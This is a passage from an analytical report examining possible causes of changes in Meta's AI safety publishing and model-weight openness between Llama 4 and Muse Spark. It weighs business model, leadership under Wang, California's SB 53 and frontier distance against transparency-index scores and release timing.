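Meta's business model might also explain some of what it publishes. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sold mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, and the two that served mainly consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged about 22. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and so asks for more information. Meta's reports in 2026 fit this pattern. Meta opened its API with Muse Spark 1.1, and the evaluation report for that model is dated the day of the launch. The report on the original Muse Spark,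 mainly a free app, is dated 20 days after launch. Meta had not yet published the full report on Muse Spark Open, which is free to most users, when it released the weights.

Three releases are too few to prove much. Meta also had the same advertising business in 2023, when it topped the transparency index, and in 2025, when it lost half its score, so a change in how it made money didn't cause the fall.

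### Leadership

The first flagship model Meta released after Wang arrived in June 2025 came with a long safety report, named decision-makers and results from outside testers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the change of leadership.

New leadership can't explain the drop in published testing between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, because Meta reorganised its AI teams only after Llama 4. It may explain changes made after Wang's arrival, since new managers often bring new procedures, but the timing alone doesn't show that his arrival caused them.

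Improvements in the first months under Wang would have been good evidence that the new managers were raising Meta's standards, because Meta's gap was widening and SB 53 wasn't yet in force. Meta made few improvements in that period. It refused to sign the EU code within weeks of Wang's arrival, its safety score rose by only 0.04 between the July and December editions, and it got a D- for information sharing in December. However, the new lab had no flagship to test or report on until April, and it may have been preparing its procedures in the meantime.

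Wang has also overseen opposite decisions about access, in April and October 2026. A change of managers can explain a break with earlier policy, but not a reversal six months later under the same managers. Mark Zuckerberg has run the company throughout, and his own position on openness has gone back and forth.

Some of Meta's habits also predate the AI lab and extend beyond it. The reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy but marked it down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. A new head of AI can write a better reporting protocol for the lab, but engineers will also consider how the parent company treats its critics.

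### Five changes in one year

Between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta got new AI managers, a much stronger model, a new state law to follow and new reasons to keep its work private. It also halved its distance from the frontier. Each of these changes could have led Meta to publish more about its tests and keep its weights private. Nobody can work out how much each contributed, because there is only one release before the changes and one after.

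Comparing Meta with other companies provides a little evidence. xAI faced the same California law as Meta, and its safety grade fell, so the law alone doesn't make a company careful. But xAI differs from Meta in its owner, products and history, and any of these could be the reason.

Internal records would help more. They could show, for example, whether Meta's lawyers asked for the new clauses in the framework. If Meta falls well behind again while Wang still runs the lab and SB 53 is still in force, its next release will also be a cleaner test of how distance affects its standards, because much less else will have changed.
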